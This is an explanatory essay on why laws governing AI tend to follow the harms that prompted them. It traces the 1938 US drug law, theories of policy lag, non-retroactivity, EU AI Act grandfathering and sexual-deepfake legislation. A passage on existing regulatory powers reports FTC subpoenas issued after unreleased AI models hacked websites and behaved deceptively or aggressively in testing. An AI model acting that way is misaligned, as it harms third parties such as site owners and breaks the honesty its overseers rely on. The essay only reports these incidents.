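# Why AI laws usually arrive after the harms that prompted them

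## How an incident turns into a law

Artificial intelligence (AI) laws cover such things as sexual deepfakes (faked sexual images of real people), police facial recognition, driverless cars and companion chatbots. Legislatures wrote many of these laws after a scandal, an injury or a death. The laws seldom helped the people whose cases prompted them, because a law normally applies only to what people do after it takes effect, a principle called non-retroactivity.

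The pattern is older than AI. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The paper's examples include the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused in the late 1950s. A mass poisoning in the United States in 1937 is a good case to study because a man who helped draft the law that followed wrote its history soon afterwards.

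### The elixir sulfanilamide poisonings

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely for some time, as tablets or powder, against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. From early September the firm sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that federal law did not require safety studies of new drugs, and that selling a toxic one was not illegal.

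Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of illness. Physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths on 11 October to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory isolated the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered all but about six gallons of the 240 that Massengill had distributed. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people in 15 states; the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the number at 105.

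The FDA had legal grounds for the search only by luck, because Massengill had used the wrong name for its product. An elixir is properly a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none, so its label was false and inspectors could seize it as misbranded. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it, and many more people would probably have died. The power to seize misbranded goods is a standing power, meaning authority that an agency or court already holds and can use without a new law.

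A bill to replace the 1906 statute had been before Congress since June 1933. Officials and a few outside advisers had drafted it in under three months. Cavers, a law professor who was one of those advisers, calculates in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that Congress then took five years and one day to pass a replacement. Almost every congressional district had a business the bill would affect, and newspapers feared for their advertising revenue. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935. The bill died in the House in 1936, by a vote of 190 to 70, in a quarrel over which agency should police advertisements. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it. Few voters knew any of this, and the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

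After the poisonings, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a short separate measure to bar the interstate sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe until the government had found it not unsafe. Congress added a fuller version to the old bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. *Part II* of the FDA's own history credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through.

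Cavers's account gives stronger evidence that the disaster changed what the law required than that it got the law passed. He thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass; the fight was over how strong it would be. He also conceded that none of the earlier bills would necessarily have prevented the deaths, since they would have made the elixir easier to seize but wouldn't have required anyone to test it first. The disaster led to the requirement to show that a drug was safe before selling it, while the hundreds of other provisions, on food standards, cosmetics, labels and factory inspections, came from five years of earlier work.

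### Focusing events and policy windows

The elixir caused what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on lawmakers' agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland tightened the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes Birkland's focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

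The elixir fits on every count, but the earlier drugs that failed to move Congress to act mostly do not. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained in 1937 that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. The agency had assembled an exhibit of such products, which a reporter dubbed the "Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. These harms were scattered over years and many products, so Congress had no particular reason to act in any one week.

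A law needs more than attention. Kingdon also introduced the policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. He pictured the three as separate streams that run through government and seldom meet. Experts work on proposals whether or not anyone is listening, and elections change the political mood for reasons unrelated to the problem or the proposals. A crisis can briefly bring the streams together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that the solution may need to exist beforehand, because attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work one out from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

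Legislatures often respond to a disaster by passing a bill that already exists. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress enacted drug amendments that had been pending. The same thing had happened in 1938, which was "neither the first nor the last time" that a public health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster, according to an older FDA history page. The drafts already in committee are probably a better guide to the law that would follow a future AI accident than the details of the accident.

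Disasters also often fail to produce laws. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings in the United States, which dominate the agenda but seldom change policy. When the parties are already bitterly divided on a subject, each uses the attention to push its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also report research in which single, isolated events tended not to open policy windows until experience of the same failure had accumulated. Even a problem that reaches the agenda may not lead to a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's window in two: one in which a problem meets a proposal, and another in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt it. The food and drug bill got through the first in 1933 and took another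 five years to get through the second.

### Where the time goes

Legislative lag is the time from a harm to a binding duty in force. It has five stages: recognition, drafting, passage, commencement and enforcement.

Recognition means noticing a harm and tracing it to its cause. In 1937 that took about a month from the first shipments, which is fast, but it still required careful investigation. A doctor in South Carolina told an FDA inspector that none of the five people he had given the elixir had died. The inspector asked around the town and found a fresh grave where the family, following custom, had laid out the dead man's medicines, including a bottle with the doctor's label. Four of the doctor's patients had died. Harm from an AI system rarely leaves such clear physical evidence. A person wrongly identified by a facial recognition program may never learn that the police used one, and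 when someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, people can reasonably disagree about what the chatbot contributed.

When lawmakers draft a law, they have to define what it will regulate, and the definition can be out of date before they finish it. The 1906 Act barred a list of non-nutritive substances from confectionery, but the list left out the tiny toys that some makers put in children's candy. Its list of narcotics that labels had to disclose left out a group of habit-forming sleeping drugs whose use had grown alarmingly by the 1930s. Cavers and his fellow drafters wanted to let officials add drugs to the new list as they appeared, but the Senate removed that power by 1935 and Congress never restored it.

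A law is a narrow fix if its definitions fit the incident that prompted it but miss close variants. Congress avoided this in 1938 by covering every new drug, whatever the solvent, rather than only banning diethylene glycol in medicines. Passing a statute is poor evidence that a legislature has learned much; DeLeo and colleagues note that many measures after a disaster simply give existing programmes more money. Drafting is even harder for AI. Several laws target frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and often define them by the computing power used to train them. That threshold has to be set in advance, so a later model that needs less computing power for the same abilities can fall below it.

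The food and drug bill spent most of its five years getting through Congress, and the bargaining continued after the deaths. In the spring of 1938, only months after the poisonings, apple growers who disliked federal limits on pesticide residue persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture replied that he would rather keep the old law than take the new one with that clause. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway, and only the final conference between the two chambers softened it.

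AI bills face opponents with more money and more technical knowledge than the apple growers had. Signé cites research that calls the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence which AI problems get attention, offer their own products as the remedy, and pay for the lobbying. Legislators have still proposed many bills. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the 118th Congress (2023–2024).

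Commencement is the date the duty becomes binding. Most of the 1938 Act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it, though the sections on new drugs, dangerous drugs and injurious cosmetics applied immediately. A delay gives companies time to redesign products and officials time to write the detailed rules, but it also gives those who lost the argument in the legislature another chance to make their case.

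Enforcing a law takes an organisation with the right staff and experience. The FDA of 1937 had inspectors in the field and decades of practice, but it was a policing agency that acted after the event. The new Act gave it a different job, judging safety evidence before a drug went on sale. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless officials refused it or gave notice that they needed longer, up to 180 days. A government that gives AI rules to a new office starts further back, with no staff and no case history. Existing agencies have problems too. Dickinson describes rulemaking in the United States as so loaded with procedure that agencies increasingly avoid it and use informal guidance instead, a condition that legal scholars call ossification.

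For new drugs, a legal duty took effect a little under ten months after the first shipments. That speed was possible because the rest of the Act had been through four years of drafting and negotiation before anyone took the elixir.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Legislating sooner is hard because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that by then "control has become costly and slow".

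Collingridge's best-known remedy is to make decisions that people can reverse when they turn out to be wrong, rather than to forbid whatever governments do not yet understand. Genus and Stirling stress other remedies of his that later writers tend to skip, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring designs that tolerate error. The elixir was easy to reverse because it had been on sale for only a few weeks, no industry depended on it, and inspectors could physically collect nearly all of it. They could not do the same with a program that thousands of people have copied.

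The pacing problem is distinct from the Collingridge dilemma, although writers often treat them as one. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". A legislature studies one product, and by the time its law is in force, companies are selling another. The Collingridge dilemma would trouble lawmakers even if a technology developed slowly, because it concerns what people know and when they know it. AI presents both problems. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, adds that even developers are immensely uncertain about future AI risks.

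Laws can also lag for reasons other than the pace of technology. Advertisers, apple growers and a fight between two agencies caused the delay between 1933 and 1938. Drug chemistry did not advance too fast for Congress in those years, so slower technology would not have shortened the delay.

People who take the pacing problem seriously disagree about what to do. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, favours soft law, which means standards and codes that courts can't enforce but that their writers can revise quickly. He defends it as Churchill defended democracy, as the worst form of governance except for all the others. Dickinson thinks legislatures should mostly stop trying to keep up with technology and let judges apply old, general rules on fraud, injury and contract to new products. The elixir is a difficult case for his view. Officials could use the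 general rule against false labels to recover the bottles because of a single word, but no rule had stopped the chemist's mixture from reaching patients.

### What politicians gain by waiting

Legislators also have their own reasons to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns in the United States to show that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, they observed that spending on prevention had fallen over the decades while spending on response had grown.

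*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a newer study, disputes the usual reading of this result, that voters do not care about prevention. It measured public opinion directly and found strong support for prevention, even among the least supportive groups and even when respondents had to accept higher taxes or less relief in exchange. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), co-author Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely as long as the spending is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and comes with an explanation of what it is meant to prevent.

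The findings conflict less than they seem to. One study asked people about prevention, while the other looked at how they voted when, presumably, few of them had it in mind. A politician can believe that voters would approve of a precaution and still doubt that they will remember it. Both studies concern public spending on disasters, so they apply to AI regulation only by analogy. The analogy may make regulation look politically easier than it is, because the companies that bear the costs of a precautionary rule know that they do, while the people it saves never find out. On AI itself, Signé reports a study by Schiff which found that public attention on social media influenced Congress when the discussion was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

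Lawmakers face more pressure to act after a harm than before it, because the victims are then identifiable people whose families can ask for a law. In 1937, a mother whose daughter Joan had been poisoned by a medicine wrote to President Roosevelt that she could still hear the girl's screams, and asked him to stop the sale of such medicines.

Occasionally a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, also leads to a law. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 Act with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster on the scale of those in Germany and England. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, having seen the harm abroad.

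## Why a new law seldom reaches the harm that prompted it

The 1938 Act's safety requirement did not apply to Massengill, which had sold its elixir the year before. The company paid a fine under the 1906 Act for the elixir's false label. The rule against applying new laws to past conduct is close to absolute for crimes, but it is weaker for damages and other civil duties, which a legislature can usually impose retroactively if it says so clearly.

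### Criminal law

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto ("after the fact") laws in two clauses, one for Congress and one for the states. Neither clause defines the term. Lawyers still use the definition that Justice Samuel Chase gave in 1798 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Calder v. Bull*, a dispute over a will. He listed four kinds of law:

1. a law that makes an act criminal, and punishes it, when it was innocent at the time;
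2. a law that makes a crime more serious than it was when the offender committed it;
3. a law that increases the punishment for a past crime;
4. a law that changes the rules of evidence so that a court can convict on less or different proof than it needed at the time of the crime.

Because of the last item, a legislature that lowered the standard of proof for convicting someone of making a sexual deepfake could not apply the lower standard to images made the year before the change.

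The Calders lost their case. The Connecticut legislature had ordered a new hearing on the will after the time for an appeal had run out, and at that hearing they lost property that an earlier ruling had given them. Chase thought laws of this kind were generally unjust, but he read the constitutional ban as covering only criminal punishment. The courts have kept to that reading, though some scholars think it was a mistake. Evan Zoldan, for example, concludes in a 2015 article listed in a Georgetown Law bibliography that Americans originally understood the ban to cover civil laws as well.

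Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, contains a similar rule. A court may not convict anyone for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when they did it, or impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. The one exception is for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law that "civilised nations" recognised. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), governments cannot suspend this protection even in wartime.

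Article 7 also bars courts from extending an existing offence by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. If a country's law on intimate images covers only photographs and recordings, a court cannot extend it to an AI-generated picture on the grounds that the picture resembles a photograph. A law passed the following year will not cover that picture either. Judges may clarify an offence from case to case, but only if a person could have foreseen the result.

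A government also cannot avoid Article 7 by calling a punishment administrative. The European Court of Human Rights considers how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is (the most important criterion) and how severe the penalty could be. A large enough fine on an AI company might therefore count as criminal, in which case a legislature could not backdate it.

### Damages and other civil claims

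Barbara Landgraf worked the night shift at a plastic-bag factory in Tyler, Texas, until she resigned in January 1986 after repeated harassment by a co-worker. A federal trial court found that the harassment had caused her mental anguish but was not severe enough to justify her resignation. Without a finding that the resignation was justified, civil rights law at the time allowed her no damages, so she received nothing. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let victims of intentional discrimination claim up to $300,000 from the largest employers. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that she could not use the new law.

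Justice John Paul Stevens set out the test that federal courts still use to decide whether a new statute applies to earlier events. If Congress expressly said which cases the statute covers, the court follows that. If Congress said nothing, the court asks whether applying the statute would take away rights that someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to a finished transaction. If so, the court presumes that the statute does not apply unless there is clear evidence that Congress intended it to.

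Courts apply the test to each provision separately. The right to a jury trial in the 1991 Act was a matter of procedure and, taken alone, could have applied to any later trial. Punitive damages are so close to criminal punishment that applying them retroactively would have raised a serious constitutional question. Compensatory damages were a harder case because the harassment was already illegal, so the employer could hardly claim surprise, and nobody could seriously accuse Congress of vindictiveness. Stevens still held that damages would attach an important new legal burden to past conduct.

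A year earlier, in 1990, both chambers of Congress had passed a similar bill that overrode the presumption by expressly covering earlier cases. The president vetoed it, citing its "unfair retroactivity rules" among his reasons, and a Senate vote to override him failed by 66 to 34, one short of two-thirds. The 1991 version left the language out, and Stevens thought the omission was probably one of the compromises that got it passed. People already harmed are easy to leave out in such a bargain. The companies that would have to pay them can estimate the cost and lobby against it, while most of the law's supporters still get the rule they wanted for the future.

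### The reasons for the rule, and its price

The first reason Stevens gave was fair notice, meaning that people should be able to find out what the law is and act accordingly. When an AI company decides what to test, log or block, it can only work from the rules that exist at the time.

The other reason is that legislatures respond to political pressure and may use a backdated law to punish an unpopular group. Chase traced the American ban to acts of the British Parliament that condemned named people. When Parliament moved against Sir John Fenwick in 1696, it accepted one witness although the law required two. Chase wrote that the supporters of such acts were mostly "stimulated by ambition, or personal resentment and vindictive malice". After the Civil War, American legislatures made teachers, lawyers and officials swear that they had never sympathised with the rebellion. Justia's *Ex Post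 Facto Laws*, a legal commentary, explains that courts struck the oath down because it had no reasonable relation to fitness for the work and amounted to punishment for past offences. Lawmakers would face a similar temptation in the weeks after a fatal AI accident.

Non-retroactivity often leaves the first victims with no remedy under the law that followed their injuries. Landgraf had not prompted the 1991 Act, but she was the kind of person it was meant to help, and she lost even though the usual fairness arguments against retroactivity were weak in her case. Stevens conceded that applying a new statute to past events will often serve its purpose better. He did not think this enough to rebut the presumption against retroactivity, because a statute is a compromise between several aims and some legislators may have voted for it only because it applied only to future events. Legislative delay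 therefore differs from delay in most other government business, because anyone harmed before the law takes effect usually remains permanently outside it.

### Products already on the market

A new law can cover existing products without being retroactive, because each sale after the law takes effect is a new act. Grandfathering, which means exempting products already on the market or giving them extra time to comply, is a political choice. Congress chose to do this in 1938, when it exempted drugs already sold under the 1906 Act from the new safety review as long as the claims on their labels stayed the same.

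Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties begin in stages, contains the Act's grandfathering rules for older products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of that article. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current wording in full. "High-risk" systems are those that must meet the Act's detailed safety requirements.

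| Product | If on the EU market or in use before | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
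| AI components of the EU's large border, visa and police databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output by 2 December 2026 |

The exemption for high-risk systems is the most generous, because it has no end date for private users. According to the amendment's preamble, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off may also keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards, without extra certification. A firm could license one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 and still be selling the same program in 2032, exempt from the new requirements.

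The company loses the exemption if it changes the design significantly. The preamble also refers to a design that "remains unchanged". Many updates could fall between the two, especially for software that its makers update every few weeks, so lawyers will probably argue about them. The rule also gives a company some reason to delay a redesign that would make its product safer, since the redesign could trigger all the other duties at once.

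The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators delayed them in a 2026 amendment because technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their enforcement authorities. The cut-off for exemption moved with the start date, so for the listed uses, any system that companies first sell during the extra 16 months is now exempt too.

General-purpose models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This deadline may have much the same effect as a permanent exemption, because developers replace their leading models within months and many of the older models will be off the market by then.

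Article 111 protects only some older systems. Its high-risk exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans outright, which since 2 December 2026 have included AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that the extra months for marking output did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties, such as those on people who use AI to make deepfakes.

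### Ways round the rule

Regulators can respond fastest to a harm that no new law covers by using powers they already have. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, after unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) says the investigation began that summer. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

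The FTC may investigate any business practice that could be unfair or deceptive to consumers. Congress gave it that power in March 1938, long before the incidents, so using it raises no problem of retroactivity. State attorneys general can also use existing laws. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

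Broadly worded laws have limits too. To show deception, the FTC would need to find that a company misled its customers, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. To show unfairness, it would need to find a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. When a model under test breaks into a website, the most obvious victim is the site's owner, who may never have been the company's customer. Recovering money is also harder since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled out the method the agency had most often used to recover money for consumers.

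Officials also choose when to use an existing power, and against whom. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the agency's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The FTC said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. An investigation can change what a company does before any court rules. Anthropic told investors that this one could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

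Injured people can also sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or under product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. In the United States, judges developed most of these rules, and when a judge extends one, the extension normally applies to the case being decided. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Manufacturers at the time generally owed a duty of care only to their direct buyers, and he had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court discarded that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) and ruled for MacPherson. Landgraf could not benefit from a new statute in this way, even though her employer had much clearer warning than Buick that the conduct was wrong.

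Families have brought suits of this kind against chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. Such a suit can help the first victim, but it is slow and expensive, and the family has to prove that the product caused the harm. Liability rules written by legislators also have cut-off dates. An EU directive of 2024 states expressly that software is a product, but it covers only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by older software must rely on rules from 1985.

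A third method is to regulate conduct that continues after the law takes effect. Stevens noted in *Landgraf* that a court order about future conduct is not retroactive, even in a lawsuit about old events, so a judge may apply a new statute when deciding whether to order someone to stop. The AI Act's marking rule works similarly. Providers of older image generators had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026, but content in circulation before 2 August can stay unmarked. The law firm Cobalt adds that the European Commission recommends marking it anyway where technically feasible.

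A crime can also continue after the law changes. Petr Rohlena abused his wife from 2000 to 2006. The Czech Republic created a specific offence of domestic abuse in 2004, and its courts convicted him of that offence for the whole period. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 7, because he had continued the abuse after the change and his earlier violence was already criminal under other provisions. The judgment therefore does not support punishing conduct that was lawful at the time.

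Finally, a legislature can impose civil liability for past conduct. In the late 1970s residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, learned that their homes stood beside thousands of tons of buried chemical waste. Congress responded with the 1980 Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up sites they polluted, even if they did so decades earlier and broke no law at the time. Hooker Chemical had stopped dumping at Love Canal in 1953, but in 1995 its successor, Occidental, agreed to pay the federal government $129 million.

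The text of the Superfund law is less openly retroactive than its reputation suggests. It covers anyone who owned or operated a site "at the time of disposal", and it excludes damage to natural resources that ended before the law passed. Courts inferred from wording like this that Congress meant the rest of the law to apply to waste dumped before it passed. After *Landgraf*, a federal judge in Alabama ruled that this wording was not clear enough, but an appeals court reversed him in *United States v. Olin* (1997). The law is also narrow, because it pays to clean up land but gives residents no damages for illness.

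Some legislatures have done more for individual victims. New York let victims of child abuse sue after the deadline had passed. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 70* cites this example and observes that some statutes are popular precisely because they are retroactive. The abuse had always been illegal, so the abusers could not complain that they lacked notice. Retroactive laws can also favour defendants. Illinois reduced the damages available under its biometric privacy law in 2024, and companies argued that the cut applied to lawsuits already under way.

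### An image older than the law

In a hypothetical American case, a man uses an AI program in November to make a sexual image of a former colleague without her consent and posts it on a social media site, where it is still online in February. A new law that takes effect on 1 January makes creating or posting such an image a crime, lets the person depicted sue for damages, and requires a platform to remove an image within two days of her request.

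The state cannot prosecute him for making the image, because he finished making it in November. It is slightly less certain that the state cannot prosecute him for posting it, because the picture is still on display. But when US courts work out deadlines for defamation suits, they generally treat a web posting as a single act, complete on the day it goes up, and his lawyer would argue for the same approach here. If the legislature had made it an offence to knowingly keep such an image on display, he would have had until 1 January to delete it, and the state could prosecute him for leaving it up after that, because that would be new conduct.

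The new right to damages does not help her either, unless the legislature expressly backdated it. She may have a claim under older law, such as harassment or invasion of privacy, if its terms fit. She can also ask a court to order him to delete the image, because the order would apply to his future conduct.

The platform has a duty to remove the image however old it is. If the woman pictured requests removal on 3 February and the platform has done nothing by the 5th, its inaction in February breaks the law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 imposes this kind of duty on platforms. The hypothetical platform owes her nothing under the new law for showing the image in November and December, and a 1996 federal statute shields platforms from most suits over what their users post.

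If the man uploads the image again in March, he commits the new offence, and she can claim damages for that posting. The same applies to a stranger who saved a copy in November and posts it elsewhere in the spring.

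## Sexual deepfakes: from the first victims to bans on the tools

Lawmakers first made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, then to make them, and in 2026 they began to ban the software that produces them. Most of these changes followed a new and easier form of abuse that existing law only partly covered.

### Face-swapped videos and the first state law

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He made them with free machine-learning software and footage from the internet. The technology site Motherboard reported on him on 11 December 2017, and within weeks another user had released a program that let people with no programming skills do the same. Reddit closed the main forum in February 2018, when it had about 90,000 subscribers.

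The actresses had few legal options. Most US states had laws against "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate pictures without the subject's consent, but legislators had written them for real pictures of the victim's body. In a face-swapped video the body is someone else's. Virginia was one of the first states to close this gap. Since 2014 its law had banned maliciously spreading nude images of a person to coerce, harass or intimidate them. From 1 July 2019 the law also protected anyone whose image was used to make a fake, if they were recognisable in it. The maximum penalty was a year in jail and a $2,500 fine.

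The change needed only a few lines because the offence already existed. Making a fake video was still legal, and to convict someone of posting one, prosecutors still had to prove the intent required by the original offence, such as intent to harass. A man who posted fakes of a colleague for strangers to enjoy, hoping she would never find out, might not have meant to harass her.

Five days before Virginia's amendment took effect, Motherboard reported on DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude with one click. Its developer withdrew it the next day, but copies kept circulating and other people built similar services. Face-swapping had required a lot of footage of the victim, so most victims were famous, but DeepNude needed only one photograph. By 2023, advertising for such services had grown by more than 2,400% on major platforms, according to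 the Law Gazette (2026), which also cites a count of 55 "nudify" apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's.

### Westfield, Aledo and Taylor Swift

In October 2023 girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had used an AI tool to make nude pictures of them and passed the pictures around. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, was 14. Earlier that month a student in Aledo, Texas, had done the same to 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends. My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act* recounts that he made the nudes from innocent photographs and posted them anonymously on Snapchat.

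The criminal law of the time fitted these cases badly. New Jersey's privacy statute dealt with pictures and recordings of real bodies. Texas had made it an offence to make or distribute sexual deepfakes only a month earlier, but the offence was limited to "deep fake video", and the Aledo pictures were stills. Texas extended it to other media in 2025. Federal law on child sexual abuse material covered altered images of identifiable children, but only if the images showed sexually explicit conduct, and a simple nude might not qualify. Its penalties were also designed for adult offenders.

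The girls could sue if they knew who was responsible. A 2022 federal law lets a person claim up to $150,000 from someone who discloses an intimate image of them, and a Westfield student sued a classmate in February 2024. It was unclear whether courts would apply that law to an image generated by software. Nobody could force a platform to remove the pictures. The pictures of Berry stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until the office of US Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company.

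Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter, in January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before X suspended the account, and X then blocked searches for her name for several days. This was a far bigger focusing event than the school cases. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended, so the Senate had to pass it again in January 2026.

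The school cases led to laws sooner, probably because the families campaigned for months and could point to specific failures that a law might correct. Mani and her mother lobbied in New Jersey until April 2025, when the governor signed a law making it a crime to create or share a deepfake to commit another offence, such as harassment. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue. The law came 17 months after the girls learned of the pictures, too late to apply to the boys who made them. It also did not cover people who made such pictures with no further offence in mind, or the companies that sold the tools.

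### The Take It Down Act

Cruz introduced his bill in June 2024. It passed the Senate unanimously in February 2025 and the House by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. The Act covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images made with AI or other software and which a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the subject had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. If the subject is a child, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant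 to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

The Act does not make it an offence to create a forgery without publishing it, as when a student makes fake nude pictures of a classmate and keeps them on his phone.

The second half of the Act applies to platforms. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped version is not identical, so the victim may have to send another request. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' material, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email services are exempt. The offence took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare, as the Congressional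 Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He used AI to make a pornographic video of one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers, and he posted fabricated sexual images of boys from his neighbourhood. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

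Strahler's case is weak evidence that the new offence was needed. His campaign ran from December 2024 to June 2025, so the Act could apply only to what he published in the last few weeks of the campaign. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. These were already crimes, and they presumably account for most of the 15 years.

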